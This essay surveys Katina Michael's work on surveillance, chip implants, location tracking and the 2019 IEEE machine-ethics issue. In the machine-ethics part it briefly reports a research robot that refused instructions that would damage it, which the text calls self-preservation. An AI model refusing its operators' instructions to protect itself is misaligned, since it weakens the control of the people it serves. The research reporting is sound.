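# Katina Michael on machine ethics, surveillance and governing autonomous systems

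## From bar codes to überveillance, 1996–2010

Katina Michael (born in Sydney in 1976) is an Australian scholar of technology and society. Since the early 2000s she has written about devices that identify and locate people, and in later years about the ethics and governance of artificial intelligence. She wrote much of this work with co-authors, most often M.G. Michael, a theologian and historian according to the author's note in Michael (2022). Her other co-authors include Sarah Jean Fusco, Christine Perakslis and the privacy scholar Roger Clarke.

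Michael came to the subject from the telecommunications industry. She worked for the equipment maker Nortel Networks from 1996 to 2001. According to Technology and Society's *Katina Michael Biography and Abstracts* (2026), she worked in countries, mostly in Asia, that were then deregulating their telephone markets. In Times Higher Education's *Interview with Katina Michael* (2019), she recalled that she and her colleagues were already discussing in 1998 how the mobile phone would one day become obsolete. She was also writing a doctorate for part of her time at Nortel. The University of Wollongong, where she taught from 2002, awarded it in 2003. The Social Cyber Institute's *Professor Katina Michael* dates her joint professorship at Arizona State University to 2018–2024. She is now a professor at the University of Sydney Business School.

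She also edited two journals of the Society on Social Implications of Technology, the branch of IEEE, the engineers' professional body, that studies how technology affects people and institutions. She ran *IEEE Technology and Society Magazine* from 2011 to 2017 (from 2012, according to Arizona State University's *Katina Michael*) and was founding editor of *IEEE Transactions on Technology and Society* from 2020 to 2025.

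Michael's work as a network engineer helps explain her interest in surveillance, because it placed her well to notice a change in how telephone companies used traffic data. The companies had always measured traffic to work out how much equipment to install. Michael, Michael and Perakslis (2015), in *Überveillance, the web of things, and people*, described what happened once subscribers carried personal devices. The same measurements now also showed how a household or a single person behaved, and companies changed their selling to match.

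### Automatic identification

Automatic identification technology identifies a thing or a person without anyone typing in a name or number. In 2009 the two Michaels published a 500-page reference work on it, *Innovative Automatic Identification and Location-Based Services: From Bar Codes to Chip Implants*. The subtitle indicates both the range of technologies covered and the direction in which they were developing.

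A bar code is a number printed as stripes. A scanner needs a line of sight to read it, and in a shop the number usually identifies a kind of product, so every tin of the same soup has the same stripes. A smart card has a chip that can hold its own record, but the holder must present the card and can lend or lose it. Biometrics measure the body instead of reading a token. Clarke (2021) distinguished an account number, which belongs to one of the capacities in which a person deals with the world (customer, patient, taxpayer), from a fingerprint, which belongs to the human being behind all of them. An organisation that holds the fingerprint can therefore join up records that the person had kept apart.

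Radio-frequency identification (RFID) uses a radio field, so it does not need a scanner's line of sight. The tag in most early chip implants is passive, meaning it has no battery. Its antenna draws enough power from the reader's radio field to wake the chip, which sends back a stored number. A computer connected to the reader then looks up the number to determine the response. In *The microchipping of people and the uberveillance trajectory* (2011), a short piece for general readers, Katina Michael explained this process using the example of a front door and added that the same exchange might let in a hacker. She also called RFID the most insecure identification technology on the market, but the piece offers no evidence for this sweeping claim.

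Some people had already tried it on themselves. The hobbyist Amal Graafstra carried a tag in each hand. A cosmetic surgeon put the first, a glass cylinder 3 millimetres by 13, into his left hand through a small cut, and a family doctor injected the second into his right with a kit of the type that vets use on pets. He could use them to open his house and car and log in to a computer. The second tag had 255 bytes of memory, enough for a couple of sentences, so almost all the information such a system has about the bearer is in a database, and the tag supplies only the key to the entry. The tag doesn't store its location either. When it comes within a few centimetres of a reader, the system can locate it because the reader's position is known.

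The identifier moves closer to its bearer along the series from stripes to implants. Unlike a card, a tag under the skin is hard to put aside, and the Michaels built their argument on this property.

### From dataveillance to überveillance

The Michaels started from an older word, "dataveillance", which Clarke, an Australian consultant and researcher in information systems, first presented at a symposium in 1986, during a long public fight over a proposed national identity card. The editors of the *Oxford English Dictionary* later found two earlier uses, from 1972 and 1979. In the 1988 definition that the Michaels quote, dataveillance is the systematic use of personal data systems to investigate or monitor what one or more people do. The techniques included profiling and data matching, in which an agency compares two sets of records to find people who appear in both, or who give different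 answers in each. Clarke coined the word because watching people's data cost far less than watching the people and was potentially nearly as good, so organisations could afford to watch many more of them.

An organisation watching someone in this way sees a model of the person assembled from records. Clarke calls this model the digital persona, and warns that most such models are partial, substantially wrong and misleading, because organisations build them from whatever data are available.

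M.G. Michael coined the word "überveillance." In *Introduction* (Michael, 2016), he recalled a guest lecture at Wollongong in May 2006 that ended with a student asking where all this surveillance was heading. He wanted one term for what he saw as a convergence of Big Brother, dataveillance, chip implants, RFID, satellite positioning, chapter 13 of the Book of Revelation (with its mark of the beast) and Nietzsche's *Übermensch*. Katina Michael dated the coinage to 2005 in a 2011 piece, but 2006 has better support. M.G. Michael's recollection is first-hand and detailed, the Michaels gave the May 2006 date in print a year later, and Clarke cites lecture notes from 2006. The title of the Michaels' most recent publication on the term, *Uberveillance Almost Twenty Years On* (a ten-page reader in the magazine *Computer*, January 2026), also fits 2006.

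In October 2007 Katina Michael chaired a workshop on national security with the new word "überveillance" in its title. For its proceedings, Michael and Michael (2007) wrote, in *A Note on Überveillance / A Note on Uberveillance*, the summary on which most later definitions draw. The word spread quickly, entering Australia's Macquarie Dictionary in 2008, and McIlwain, Michael and Michael (2009) reported in *Vote 1 uberveillance* that it was in the running for word of the year. Michael and Michael (2010) restated the summary for engineers in *Toward a state of Überveillance*, published in *IEEE Technology and Society Magazine*.

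The Michaels' argument begins with the gaps in dataveillance, which records people only when they deal with an organisation, such as when they pay, apply for something or cross a border. It also relies on equipment outside the body. Surveillance would be continuous if the device were, in the Michaels' phrase, "always on" and "always with you". A mobile phone comes close, but its owner can leave it in a drawer. Only a device inside the body is always with the person, so the Michaels place the "ultimate implementation" of überveillance there. They expect dataveillance to continue, with its records used to interpret the new data.

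An embedded device on a network can at any moment record who a person is, where they are and what time it is. The watcher wants to use this data to infer why the person went there, what came of it, and even how the person plans and thinks. These inferences are guesses about the person's mind and purposes, whereas identity, location and time are measurements, at least if the device works.

The Michaels' central claim here is that omnipresence "will not always equate with omniscience". They list three resulting dangers, misinformation, misinterpretation and manipulation of information, which call for different remedies. If someone copies the number on a tag and uses it at another door, the record is false, and better security would help. If a woman visits a clinic to collect a friend and an insurer concludes that she is ill, the insurer has misread an accurate record, and no improvement to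 the chip would help. If an official picks out six hours that look compromising from a blameless year, the record is being misused, and the remedy is a legal one. Michael and Michael (2009) emphasised the second danger in *Uberveillance*, an article for the magazine *Quadrant*. They wrote that most of the surrounding context would be missing, and quoted their colleague Marcus Wigan: "context is all."

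### From where to why

The claim about inference is the most important part of the argument, but the illustration the Michaels chose for it in 2010 does not work. They wrote that facts do not always add up to truth, and pointed to the exclusive disjunction of formal logic, where two true statements yield a false one. An exclusive disjunction has the form "one or the other, but not both". If Ann was at the station and wore a red coat, then the sentence "Ann was at the station or wore a red coat, but not both" is false. But a watcher has no use for that sentence and instead asserts the two facts together, and two true statements joined by "and" always make a true statement. The error comes in the next step, when the watcher draws a conclusion that the true facts do not entail.

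A hypothetical example, not taken from the Michaels' work, shows how badly inferences from location data can go wrong. Suppose a government monitors 1,000,000 people, of whom 100 are planning an attack. Its system flags suspicious movements, correctly flagging 99% of the planners and clearing 99% of everyone else. It will flag 99 planners and 9,999 of the other 999,900 people, so fewer than one in a hundred of its 10,098 flags is for a planner. This happens because planners are so rare, even if every coordinate in the database is correct. An implant that reported positions to the centimetre would not fix it.

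A defender of consolidated surveillance can make a good case that adding sources of evidence quickly reduces these errors. If a second source, such as payment records, is also right 99% of the time and its mistakes are independent of the first's, running it on the people already flagged leaves about 98 planners and about 100 innocent people. A third source of the same quality leaves 97 planners and one innocent person.

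That depends on whether the mistakes are unrelated, and there is reason to doubt it. A cleaner who works nights next to an embassy will look odd in the location data, the street camera footage and the payment records (a coffee at four in the morning, always in the same street), all for the same reason. The second and third sources then can't clear the cleaner, because they repeat the first source's mistake. Knowing about the job would, and that knowledge is context in Wigan's sense. The Michaels' conclusion therefore holds in a narrower form than they gave it. Constant observation goes wrong when the target is rare and the sources share blind spots, but it may work quite well when the target is common or the sources are truly independent.

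Clarke's writing shows another limit of the argument from error. He holds that people tracked in this way are threatened as much by correct inferences about their actions, attitudes, intentions and associates as by wrong ones. The Michaels' main charge would not apply to a system that never made a mistake, yet such a system might be more frightening because of its accuracy. In an interview with M.G. Michael, Clarke (2013) objected that surveillance chills behaviour, association and speech, and so threatens democracy. This objection does not depend on accuracy, and the case against überveillance needs it as well as the argument from error.

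### Objections to the concept

Clarke has also analysed the word "überveillance" itself, in a largely sympathetic way. He spoke on it at the 2007 workshop, and his article *What is Uberveillance?* directly followed the Michaels' own in the 2010 issue of the magazine. He finds three meanings in the prefix. In the first, which he calls apocalyptic "but regrettably, not unrealistic", surveillance covers all space and all time and makes some organisation all-seeing, perhaps even all-knowing, at least about a particular person or object. In the second, *über* means exaggerated, and the surveillance goes beyond what its justification supports. In the third, it means something like "master", and several streams of surveillance are consolidated into one.

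Each meaning requires a different test of whether überveillance exists. A researcher could test the first by measuring coverage and the third by looking for agreements to share data. The second requires a judgement of proportion, which depends on more than a scheme's size and on which reasonable people will differ. None of the three requires an implant, though the Michaels' definition and the dictionary's both depend on one. The first meaning also assumes an all-knowing organisation, which the Michaels say constant surveillance will fail to produce. The two positions are compatible if the organisation only believes itself all-knowing and acts on that belief, which is probably what the Michaels fear. Clarke does not regard having several meanings as a defect; in 2021 he called überveillance a rich construct, open to several interpretations for that reason. That is fair enough for a word meant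 to start a discussion, but in an argument, the plentiful evidence of data-sharing, which supports the third meaning, can easily pass for evidence of the first.

The concept's novelty is also open to question. In the same year as the Michaels' note, the sociologists Monahan and Wall (2007) described a three-stage form of monitoring in *Somatic Surveillance*. Sensors on or in the body turn heart rate, temperature or hormone levels into data. A network carries the data, so that the body becomes one of its nodes. Then a person or an automatic process uses the data to intervene in the body. Their cases were a research programme for American soldiers' uniforms that would report a soldier's condition to commanders and might release drugs or seal a wound; commercial wearable health monitors; and RFID implants that identify hospital patients.

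Somatic surveillance and überveillance overlap heavily. Michael, Fusco and Michael (2008), in *A research note on ethics in the emerging age of überveillance*, used the same image of the tracked person as an "active node in the network". But the two ideas differ at the last stage. Monahan and Wall focus on physiology, and for them monitoring becomes surveillance when it feeds back into control of the body. The Michaels focus on identity, place and time, and on what a watcher concludes from them; no one need intervene in the body. A pump that adjusts a patient's dose by remote command is a clear case of somatic surveillance but, if nobody uses it to track the patient, a poor case of überveillance. The reverse is true of a hidden locator that reports to an employer. Monahan and Wall are also more cautious than the Michaels. They deny that such systems are inherently bad, and direct attention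 to the money and institutional power behind them.

The most damaging objection is that a passive tag is technically unable to do what the definition requires. It responds only when a reader is within range. To follow someone through a city, it would need a power supply, a way to determine its position and a transmitter, and the glass cylinders implanted in Graafstra's hands had none of these. By the Michaels' own distinction, a passive implant provides periodic data, one entry for each door, which amounts to dataveillance with the card moved under the skin. The phone sent data almost constantly but fell short of the definition because it stayed outside the body. Katina Michael's 2011 piece conflates the two. It moves from a tag that opens a door to microchips that "will" supply speed, altitude, heart rate and position to within a metre, but its examples of such measurement are devices people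 wore, such as the fitness monitors of Australian cricketers.

The Michaels have two replies. One is that überveillance is an "emerging concept" whose application and power had not fully arrived by 2010. This has some force. Clarke recalls that in the early 1990s an editor resisted a passage predicting that people would call for chips in humans, because she thought it alarmist and technically unrealistic. By his reckoning, the first human implant followed in 1998. Monahan and Wall add a reason for studying devices before they work. They concede that RFID implants did not yet monitor any bodily function and that many of the systems they discuss were still largely fictitious, but point out that promises about the future were already attracting money and support. Still, a forecast without a date is hard to test. In 2016 M.G. Michael wrote that most people in the debate expected an "uberveillance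 society" sooner rather than later, and in 2024 Katina Michael repeated that the two of them strongly expected networked devices to enter many, if not most, people's bodies.

The other reply is that überveillance includes all the earlier kinds of surveillance, so cameras, phones and databases count as parts of it. This answers the charge that the concept describes nothing real, but it leaves the role of the implant unclear. If a phone is enough, überveillance arrived years ago and the implant is a detail. If the implant is essential, the facts about phones and databases, however alarming, do not show that überveillance is on its way. The Michaels want the concept to carry both the urgency of surveillance that already exists and the horror of the implant, but these depend on different definitions.

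Some of that horror is religious in origin, and here Clarke differed from M.G. Michael. Asked in the interview about the mark of the beast, Clarke said that "666" symbolism made him uncomfortable and that he preferred evidence from experience of the physical world. He didn't deny that arguments based on it were legitimate, but he doubted that they won over many uncommitted people. Whether or not people express it in religious terms, revulsion at a physical intrusion into the self affects whether they would ever accept an implant. M.G. Michael read the surveys and interviews done by 2016 as showing that microchipping people divides opinion sharply.

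## Studies of implants and location tracking, 2003–2015

### The implant cases

VeriChip, an American company, sold the best-known early chip implant for people, and marketed it first to hospitals. If a patient arrived unconscious, staff could pass a reader over the arm and use the chip's number to look up the patient's medical record in a database. Masters and Michael (2007), in *Lend me your arms*, gave the price as US$200 plus $10 a month. They also noted that the implant might not sell, because hospitals had little reason to buy readers until many patients had chips, and a chip was useless to a patient whose hospital had no reader.

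In their 2010 article the Michaels collected other uses of implants. The Baja Beach Club in Barcelona offered them to its regulars. Katina Michael visited the club in 2009 and later told the online magazine Coda Story that it had chipped more than a hundred patrons. CityWatcher.com, an American video-surveillance company, implanted employees who needed to enter a secure room. In the Indonesian province of Papua, legislators proposed chipping people with HIV. The consequences of refusing varied widely. A club-goer who refused had to carry a wallet, an employee might fear losing the job, and a patient in Papua would have had no choice. Clarke describes some early human implants as nominally consensual but in fact made under duress.

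The 2010 article put the number of implantees at about 2,000 and cited forecasts that companies would sell between 1 million and 1.4 million chips by 2020. Sales fell far short of that. VeriChip merged with another company in 2009 to form PositiveID, which stopped marketing the implant the next year. Later growth came mostly from enthusiasts. CBN's *Why Implanted Microchips in Humans Could Go Mainstream Sooner than Later* reported only "thousands" of implantees in countries like Germany and Sweden, and even 10,000 would be 1% of the lower forecast.

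### Consent, control and the law

In 2005 the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the European Commission, issued an opinion on implants that process information. According to Perakslis and Michael's *Indian Millennials*, the group said that nobody should use such implants to manipulate mental functions or change a person's identity, and that data protection principles should cover any data the implants hold. The group called implants used for surveillance a threat to human dignity, but allowed that security or safety might justify them.

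The Michaels rejected that kind of compromise, arguing that there can be no "balance" between privacy and security while someone else controls the device or its data. A balance would require the person with the implant to weigh one good against the other and then hold the operator to the bargain, but the operator can find new uses for the data later. Masters and Michael gave the example of a chip that pays road tolls, whose readings could later be used to issue automatic speeding fines. The driver agreed only to the first use, can't remove the chip without surgery, and has no real way of checking whether it has been switched off.

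This argument is too broad as a general rule. A cardiologist can reprogram a pacemaker and its maker may hold the data, yet hardly any patient would prefer to go without one. The argument is much stronger against a device that does its bearer little good, such as an employer's door pass. It also suggests a remedy short of prohibition, which is to give bearers control of the device and its data.

Amal Graafstra, the hobbyist with a tag in each hand, already had that control, because he had chosen the tags himself and no company kept a register of his movements. In 2010 he wrote a long conference paper with the Michaels on the subculture of implantees. They deserve credit for the paper, since his example is the best reply to their argument. Katina Michael's 2011 piece mentions two other implantees, Jonathan Oxer of Melbourne, whose house adjusted its settings to his implant, and Joe Wooller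 of Perth, who opened his house, car and motorbike with his hand.

Two worries remain despite the reply. Researchers have cloned some RFID tags, so a stranger might copy a key that its owner can't easily replace. Hobbyists may also make the practice look normal before less willing people face it. Clarke expected offenders' tags to move from their ankles into their bodies, with the authorities presenting the change as a convenience the wearer had chosen. But his prediction is about institutions, so it gives no reason to stop Graafstra.

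American legislators concentrated on forced implantation. Wisconsin banned compulsory implants in 2006, with a penalty of up to $10,000 for each day of violation, and North Dakota followed. In their 2010 article, the Michaels mistakenly call John Hoeven, who signed the North Dakota law, governor of Wisconsin. Perakslis and Michael also list California, Missouri and Georgia among the states with such laws. Georgia's Microchip Consent Act of 2010 applies even in a state of emergency and allows only physicians to perform voluntary implants.

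A ban on forced implants does little to prevent pressure. An employer could still offer a bonus or better shifts to staff who get chipped. The ban also doesn't settle who may consent for a person who can't. Masters and Michael asked whether the guardian of someone with Alzheimer's disease has the right to impose a chip, and left the question open.

### What the studies could show

Masters and Michael wanted to describe implants as they existed, because most of the published material they found was speculation or news. They used usability context analysis, which resembles a case study but examines an application of a product, such as building access, while a case study might examine a person or a firm. They sorted the applications into control, convenience and care, and concluded that control was dominant because it was also present in the other two.

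This is the most repeated finding of the implant research, and it depends a good deal on how Masters and Michael defined control. They counted any use that gives a third party power over the implantee, but also any use that gives implantees power over an aspect of their own lives, such as opening their own front door or monitoring their own blood sugar. People worry about implants because of the first kind of power, and a study that separated it from the second might have reached a different result. The paper does establish the more modest point that the same identifying tag can serve all three purposes, so a chip that someone accepts for medical reasons could later serve an employer.

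In 2005 Christine Perakslis and Robert Wolk surveyed college students on how willing they would be to have a chip implanted for various purposes, and Perakslis repeated the questions in 2010. The share who were unwilling fell from 55% to 32.6% for a chip against identity theft, from 42% to 22.1% for one that might save their lives, and from 50% to 33.7% for one to increase national security. For identity theft, more than half of that drop was a shift to the neutral answer. Willingness jumped only for the lifesaving chip, by 24.4 percentage points. Most of the 2005 students had left college by 2010, so the surveys compare two groups and can't show that anyone changed their mind.

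In an electronic survey, Perakslis and Michael then asked 453 small business owners in four countries whether chips under employees' skin would be a more secure way to identify them.

| Country | Owners asked | Answered yes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 111 | 46 | 41% |
| Australia | 114 | 15 | 13% |
| United States | 117 | 11 | 9% |
| United Kingdom | 111 | 9 | 8% |

The gap between India and the other countries is so wide that it is very unlikely to be chance. Perakslis and Michael also reported an effect of generation, because 34% of millennials said yes and only 8% of baby boomers did. But most of the extra support among millennials may have come from Indians, who made up 62 of the 92 millennials in the survey. If age made no difference, and Indian millennials said yes at the average rate for India and the rest at the average rate for the other three countries combined, about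 29 millennials would have said yes. The actual number was 31.

The question was also about security, and an owner could think a chip very secure and still refuse to have one. When Perakslis and Michael asked Indian millennials how they would feel about being chipped, the replies ranged from "Cool" to "I won't agree to it", and many were indifferent. They acknowledge three limitations: small business owners may be unusually open to risk, security threats were on people's minds in India at the time, and they did not control for religion.

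How respondents were recruited limits surveys like these more than how many there were. Differences between groups can be informative, but the percentages can't be generalised to a whole country. *Are we Ready to Use Microchip Implants?* (2021) has the same weakness, because its 804 respondents in three European countries were a convenience sample, chosen because they were easy to reach. In a 2010 poll of 1,000 people by BITKOM, a German industry group, 23% said they would accept a chip for certain benefits and 72% said they would not under any circumstances. That 23% would amount to millions of Germans, and far fewer have had chips implanted, but nobody has offered them the benefits the pollsters described.

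### The mark of the beast

Chapter 13 of the Book of Revelation describes a mark on the right hand or forehead, without which nobody may buy or sell. Many Christians have pointed out that a chip in the hand that pays for drinks closely resembles this mark.

It is hard to say how far this belief puts people off implants. Perakslis, Michael and colleagues (2014), in *Perceived barriers for implanting microchips in humans*, asked the 453 business owners to choose from six barriers to implanting chips in staff. Their answers differed by country on technical problems, health risks and, most strongly, the right to control one's own body, but not significantly on the mark of the beast. This doesn't show how much the belief matters, because a barrier can show no difference between countries when it matters greatly in all of them or hardly at all in any. There is better evidence that religion matters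 in the United States, where Pew Research Center (2016) found that brain chips were one of the few scientific issues on which people's views were strongly connected with their religion. However, Pew asked about devices to improve healthy minds, and people may feel differently about a tag that opens doors.

For M.G. Michael the theme is more than a fact about public opinion. Writing after a United Nations forum in 2016, he called chipping people "categorically" the wrong path. One of his reasons was that people have a right to sin, by which he meant falling short of the marks we set ourselves, and to be redeemed where nobody is watching. A secular reader can accept most of this, because people who expect every lapse to stay on record have less room to experiment, fail and change. Clarke, who calls himself "positively agnostic", disliked the 666 symbolism but wanted to protect much the same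 thing when he wrote that people need private space, in public as well as behind closed doors.

Clarke's remarks come from an interview in *Uberveillance and the Social Implications of Microchip Implants*, a 2014 volume that the Michaels edited. In another chapter, *Willingness to Adopt RFID Implants*, Perakslis (2014) used the Myers-Briggs questionnaire, which many psychologists consider unreliable, to look for links between personality type and willingness to adopt an implant.

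### Tracking the devices people carry

Satellite positioning spread while the implant market stalled. In *The Emerging Ethics of Humancentric GPS Tracking and Monitoring*, Michael, McNamee and Michael (2006) reviewed its use to track parolees, employees, children and people with dementia. They sorted the ethical questions under privacy, accuracy, property and accessibility, four headings that the information systems scholar Richard Mason had proposed in 1986.

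Their most practical idea was that a watcher seldom needs a continuous record. A parent needs to know if a child is not at school, and a parole officer needs to know if a parolee leaves the permitted area, so a system could send an alert only when one of these things happens. This would also save the watchers work. An officer in Georgia with 17 parolees complained that going through the data for each of them could take an hour every morning.

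They also argued that police should need a warrant to attach a tracker to a suspect's car. Some American judges had reasoned that a tracker merely does what an officer following the car could do. Michael and colleagues answered that people are more likely to notice someone following them, that a tracker works where an officer can't follow, and that software can analyse its output at once. They wrongly cited the case of William Jackson, a murderer whose truck police had tracked, as a ruling that no warrant was needed. The Washington Supreme Court had held in that case, in 2003, that the state constitution required one. The law came closer to their position in 2012, when the US Supreme Court held in *United States v. Jones* that attaching a tracker to a car to monitor its movements counts as a search.

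In a companion study, reported in *Location-Based Intelligence* (2006), Michael, McNamee and colleagues tracked one volunteer for two weeks with a GPS receiver. They plotted position, speed, distance, time and elevation on a digital map and used the volunteer's diary to interpret them. In his thesis, *Ethical Issues arising from the Real Time Tracking and Monitoring of People*, McNamee drew five issues from the observation: accuracy, the editing of track data, the volunteer's travel behaviour, the detail of the map and the volunteer's awareness of being tracked. Editing matters because someone who can move a point on the map can fabricate an alibi or an accusation.

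Tracking one volunteer for two weeks can show that location readings are able to reveal a person's routine. One person is too small a sample to show how often the readings mislead, or how people in general behave when they know about the tracker.

Katina Michael later ran an informal version with her own data. She gave her students three days of her GPS readings, taken every 30 seconds, and asked what she had been doing. The receiver had wrongly placed her in Derby, in England, so the students concluded that she had travelled there and back from Kiama, on the Australian coast. They also concluded that she had driven at 260 kilometres an hour. She told Coda Story that they all got it wrong "because we trust the data". The story illustrates deference to computers well, but it is a weak example of her usual point that context is missing, because the coordinates themselves were false. A simple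 check for impossible speeds would have caught the errors.

A 2013 article by Katina Michael and Clarke in *Computer Law & Security Review* centres on the step from locating a phone to tracking it. A single reading gives a location. Readings taken every 30 seconds come to 2,880 a day, and when they are tied to the same phone and sorted by time, they form a track. An analyst can use the track to work out where the owner sleeps and works, and where they are probably going next. Connecting a call requires the phone's rough location, so nobody has to plant a tracker, and police can follow many more people than they could on foot. Clarke later wrote that tracking can be retrospective, real-time or prospective. A warrant rule written for trackers on cars may miss retrospective tracking, because the phone company already has the records.

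Michael and Clarke found few safeguards and called on legislatures to create them through domestic law and international agreement. They were especially critical of agencies that wanted to track people covertly and without a judge's warrant. Michael had previously found that legislatures are slow, and in *The Importance of Scenarios* she and Laura Perusco had tried another way of preparing for the technology. They wrote short stories about a plausible future to identify the problems of location services before they arose.

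In 2013 Michael and the computer ethicist Keith Miller edited an issue of the magazine *Computer* on the opportunities and risks of big data. In these years she also warned about household appliances that would send information about their owners to the companies that sold them. The workshops on national security brought together academics and people from policing and government. She also served on the board of the Australian Privacy Foundation, an advocacy group that Clarke chaired for several years.

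### Watching from below

The engineer Steve Mann, who built early wearable cameras, developed the idea of sousveillance, in which people watch the powerful who are watching them. David Brin, a science fiction writer, went further in *The Transparent Society* (1998) and argued that openness in every direction protects freedom better than secrecy does. One of his examples was putting cameras in the rooms where guards monitor street cameras, so the public could watch the guards.

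Clarke replied that this would require the powerful to give up power, or someone able to make them, and called the idea "fanciful". By 2025, in *Digiveillance as a Legitimate IS Research Domain*, he had softened this to "somewhat idealistic". His objection applies to cameras in control rooms, which the police would have to allow. It is weaker for a demonstrator with a phone, who needs no such permission. But the demonstrator's film achieves little unless a court or an employer acts on it, so the demonstrator still depends partly on institutions.

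*Be Vigilant: There Are Limits to Veillance*, a 2014 chapter by the Michaels and Perakslis, examined the limits of veillance. One limit is that a camera records only what it faces. In a 2013 interview with the film-maker Jordan Brown, Katina Michael pointed out that an officer with a body-worn camera can censor the record by looking away. She thought bystanders' films could also mislead if they left out the provocation before the police used force. Having both recordings helps, but only if the police release theirs.

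Another limit is the effect on bystanders. Hayes, who spoke at a meeting of police, investigators, academics and artists about Australian trials of body-worn cameras, was uneasy about devices that also logged location. People who film the police also film passers-by, who have not agreed to it. Drones make this worse because the pilot may be out of sight, whereas people can usually see who is holding up a phone and object.

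### Implants in the brain

Katina Michael returned to implants when Coda Story asked her about Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain-implant company. She called it "really late in the game", since companies had been demonstrating a business case for implants since about 1998. She still considered control the dominant theme. She particularly feared that implants would be justified as care, with people who have dementia or schizophrenia, or who are in prison, being told that the implant was for their own good.

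Many of the people Michael had interviewed over the years wanted the technology to stay outside the body, where they could take it off for a day, and she agreed. She said the bearer of an implant might switch it off while someone else went on tracking it remotely. Whether that is possible depends on the device. Graafstra's tags can't transmit without a reader nearby, but a brain implant with its own battery and radio could, if its maker designed it that way. A paralysed person who can't get the same benefit from a headset may also have to give up that benefit to keep the device outside the body. In those cases her objection applies less to the implant than to who controls its software and data, and whether the patient can really turn it off.

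## The 2019 special issue on machine ethics

With implants, Michael worried mostly about who controls the device. Machines that make their own decisions raise a different problem, because nobody controls them from moment to moment. In March 2019 Michael edited an issue of *Proceedings of the IEEE* on that problem with the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientists Jeremy Pitt and Vanessa Evers. All four signed the opening editorial, so its ideas belong to the group.

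In *Machine Ethics*, Winfield, Michael and colleagues split the ethics of AI into two branches. The larger one covers how people should behave when they build, sell and use these systems, and it produced seven sets of principles in 2017 alone. The smaller one, machine ethics, is about how to make the machines themselves act ethically. The editors gave most of the issue to machine ethics because they expected that driverless cars and diagnostic software would soon have to make choices with ethical consequences, whether or not anyone had prepared them to. They counted a system as autonomous if it makes the low-level decisions itself, even when a person supervises it and can step in.

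### Four kinds of ethical agent

The editors took their vocabulary from James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, who distinguished four kinds of ethical agent in 2006. His 2009 article for general readers, *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, gives these examples.

| Kind | Defining feature | Moor's example |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical impact agent | Its actions help or harm people, whether or not anyone intended it | A watch that gets its owner to appointments on time |
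| Implicit ethical agent | Its designers built it to avoid unethical outcomes | A cash machine that checks the balance and pays out the right sum |
| Explicit ethical agent | It reasons about ethics when it decides how to act | The robots in Isaac Asimov's stories, which consult three laws |
| Full ethical agent | It makes and can justify moral judgements, and has consciousness, intentions and free will | A normal adult human |

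Winfield and colleagues held that nearly every real AI system has some ethical impact, and that any system that can cause harm should be at least an implicit ethical agent. A program that recommends prison sentences can ruin a life with one wrong answer, and programs that choose which posts people see can affect an election. Moor had thought that researchers who stopped at implicit agents were settling for too little, and he wanted them to work on explicit ones.

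The editors' claim is hard to reject, partly because it is so modest. Cave, Nyrup and colleagues (2018), in *Motivations and Risks of Machine Ethics*, one of the papers in the issue, remarked that every engineering discipline should presumably aim for machines that behave acceptably. It is harder to decide what is acceptable. Everyone agrees that a cash machine shouldn't cheat its users, but people who agree that a loan program should be fair may still disagree about whether it should approve the same share of applicants from every group or hold every applicant to the same standard. Calling the program an implicit ethical agent doesn't settle that disagreement. Under the editors' scheme, a system also counts as one once its makers have redesigned it to reduce the harms they found, but a redesign is better evidence that they tried to reduce those harms than that they succeeded.

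### Five robots and five ethicists

The editors acknowledged that they had little evidence that machines could go beyond this. They knew of only five experimental demonstrations. Michael and Susan Anderson's program GenEth learned ethical principles from cases that an ethicist had already judged. Winfield's own robots simulated what was about to happen and stepped in when another robot, standing in for a person, was heading for danger. Selmer Bringsjord's group built a robot that guarded a prisoner of war and used formal logic to decide whether to hit back when attacked. Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz built one that refused instructions that would damage it. Jaeeun Shim, Ronald Arkin and Michael Pettinatti built a robot that monitored conversations between a patient and a health adviser. It reacted if the patient shouted or got up to leave, and could warn the adviser that the patient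 had once reacted badly to a medicine.

All five worked in laboratories, with what the editors called very limited ethics. The robot that refused to damage itself fits the list oddly, since self-preservation is closer to prudence than to ethics. The editors conceded that it might more properly be an implicit agent.

Researchers also sort such machines by where their rules come from. Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006), in *Why Machine Ethics?*, used "top-down" for encoding an ethical theory in software and "bottom-up" for letting a machine learn, for example through training or simulated evolution. The accepted manuscript of the editorial reverses the terms, describing training as top-down and predefined rules as bottom-up, and credits them to a 2005 paper by the same three researchers. Cave and colleagues also cite the 2005 paper, but they use the terms in the usual sense and class an earlier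 learning system of the Andersons' as bottom-up. In that sense, GenEth is bottom-up and the other four systems are top-down. An inspector can check a top-down machine by reading its rules, but has to examine the training cases of a bottom-up one.

The only test results in the editorial come from the Andersons. They showed GenEth's decisions in several areas to five ethicists, who said whether they would have made the same decisions. Agreement ranged from 75% to 100%. The most contested question was whether a care worker should accept a patient's decision about treatment as final or try to change the patient's mind.

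This result is modest, because a coin would match an ethicist about half the time on a question with two possible answers. The Andersons had also trained their systems on cases where ethicists agreed, as Cave and colleagues mention, so a panel of ethicists was likely to approve. The test is some evidence that a program can extend an existing consensus to similar cases, but much weaker evidence about cases where experts are divided. Thomas Arnold and Scheutz also objected that such a test covers only the machine's decisions, not the reasoning behind them. They preferred to verify how the machine reaches its decisions. The editors strongly agreed, even though the objection applied to the only measurement they reported.

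### Ethics or "safety plus"

Critics called these robots "safety plus" machines, which extended ordinary safety a little further but were not ethical at all. The editors answered with a thought experiment in which you stop a child, absorbed in her phone, from walking into a large hole in the pavement. You have kept her safe, but you have also done something good, because you foresaw the fall and acted out of care for her. The editors argued that an act is ethical because of the intention behind it. They granted that robots have no intentions, but said that an ethical robot embodies its designers' good intentions.

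The reply does not work, because a barrier that a council worker puts around the hole embodies the same good intention just as well as the robot does. If a designer's intention is enough to make a machine ethical, then barriers and seat belts are ethical machines too, and the critics' objection stands. If the machine needs an intention of its own, the robot does not qualify as an ethical machine.

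A better defence is based on how the machine selects its actions. Moor compared an ethical robot to a chess program, which has no consciousness but plays well because it processes the right information in the right way. A robot that predicts what each of its possible actions would do to a person, and chooses accordingly, does something a barrier cannot. The philosopher Rebecca Reilly-Cooper, whom the editors quote, thought Winfield could claim that his robots were "capable of attending to one kind of moral consideration", but not that they could choose the right action overall.

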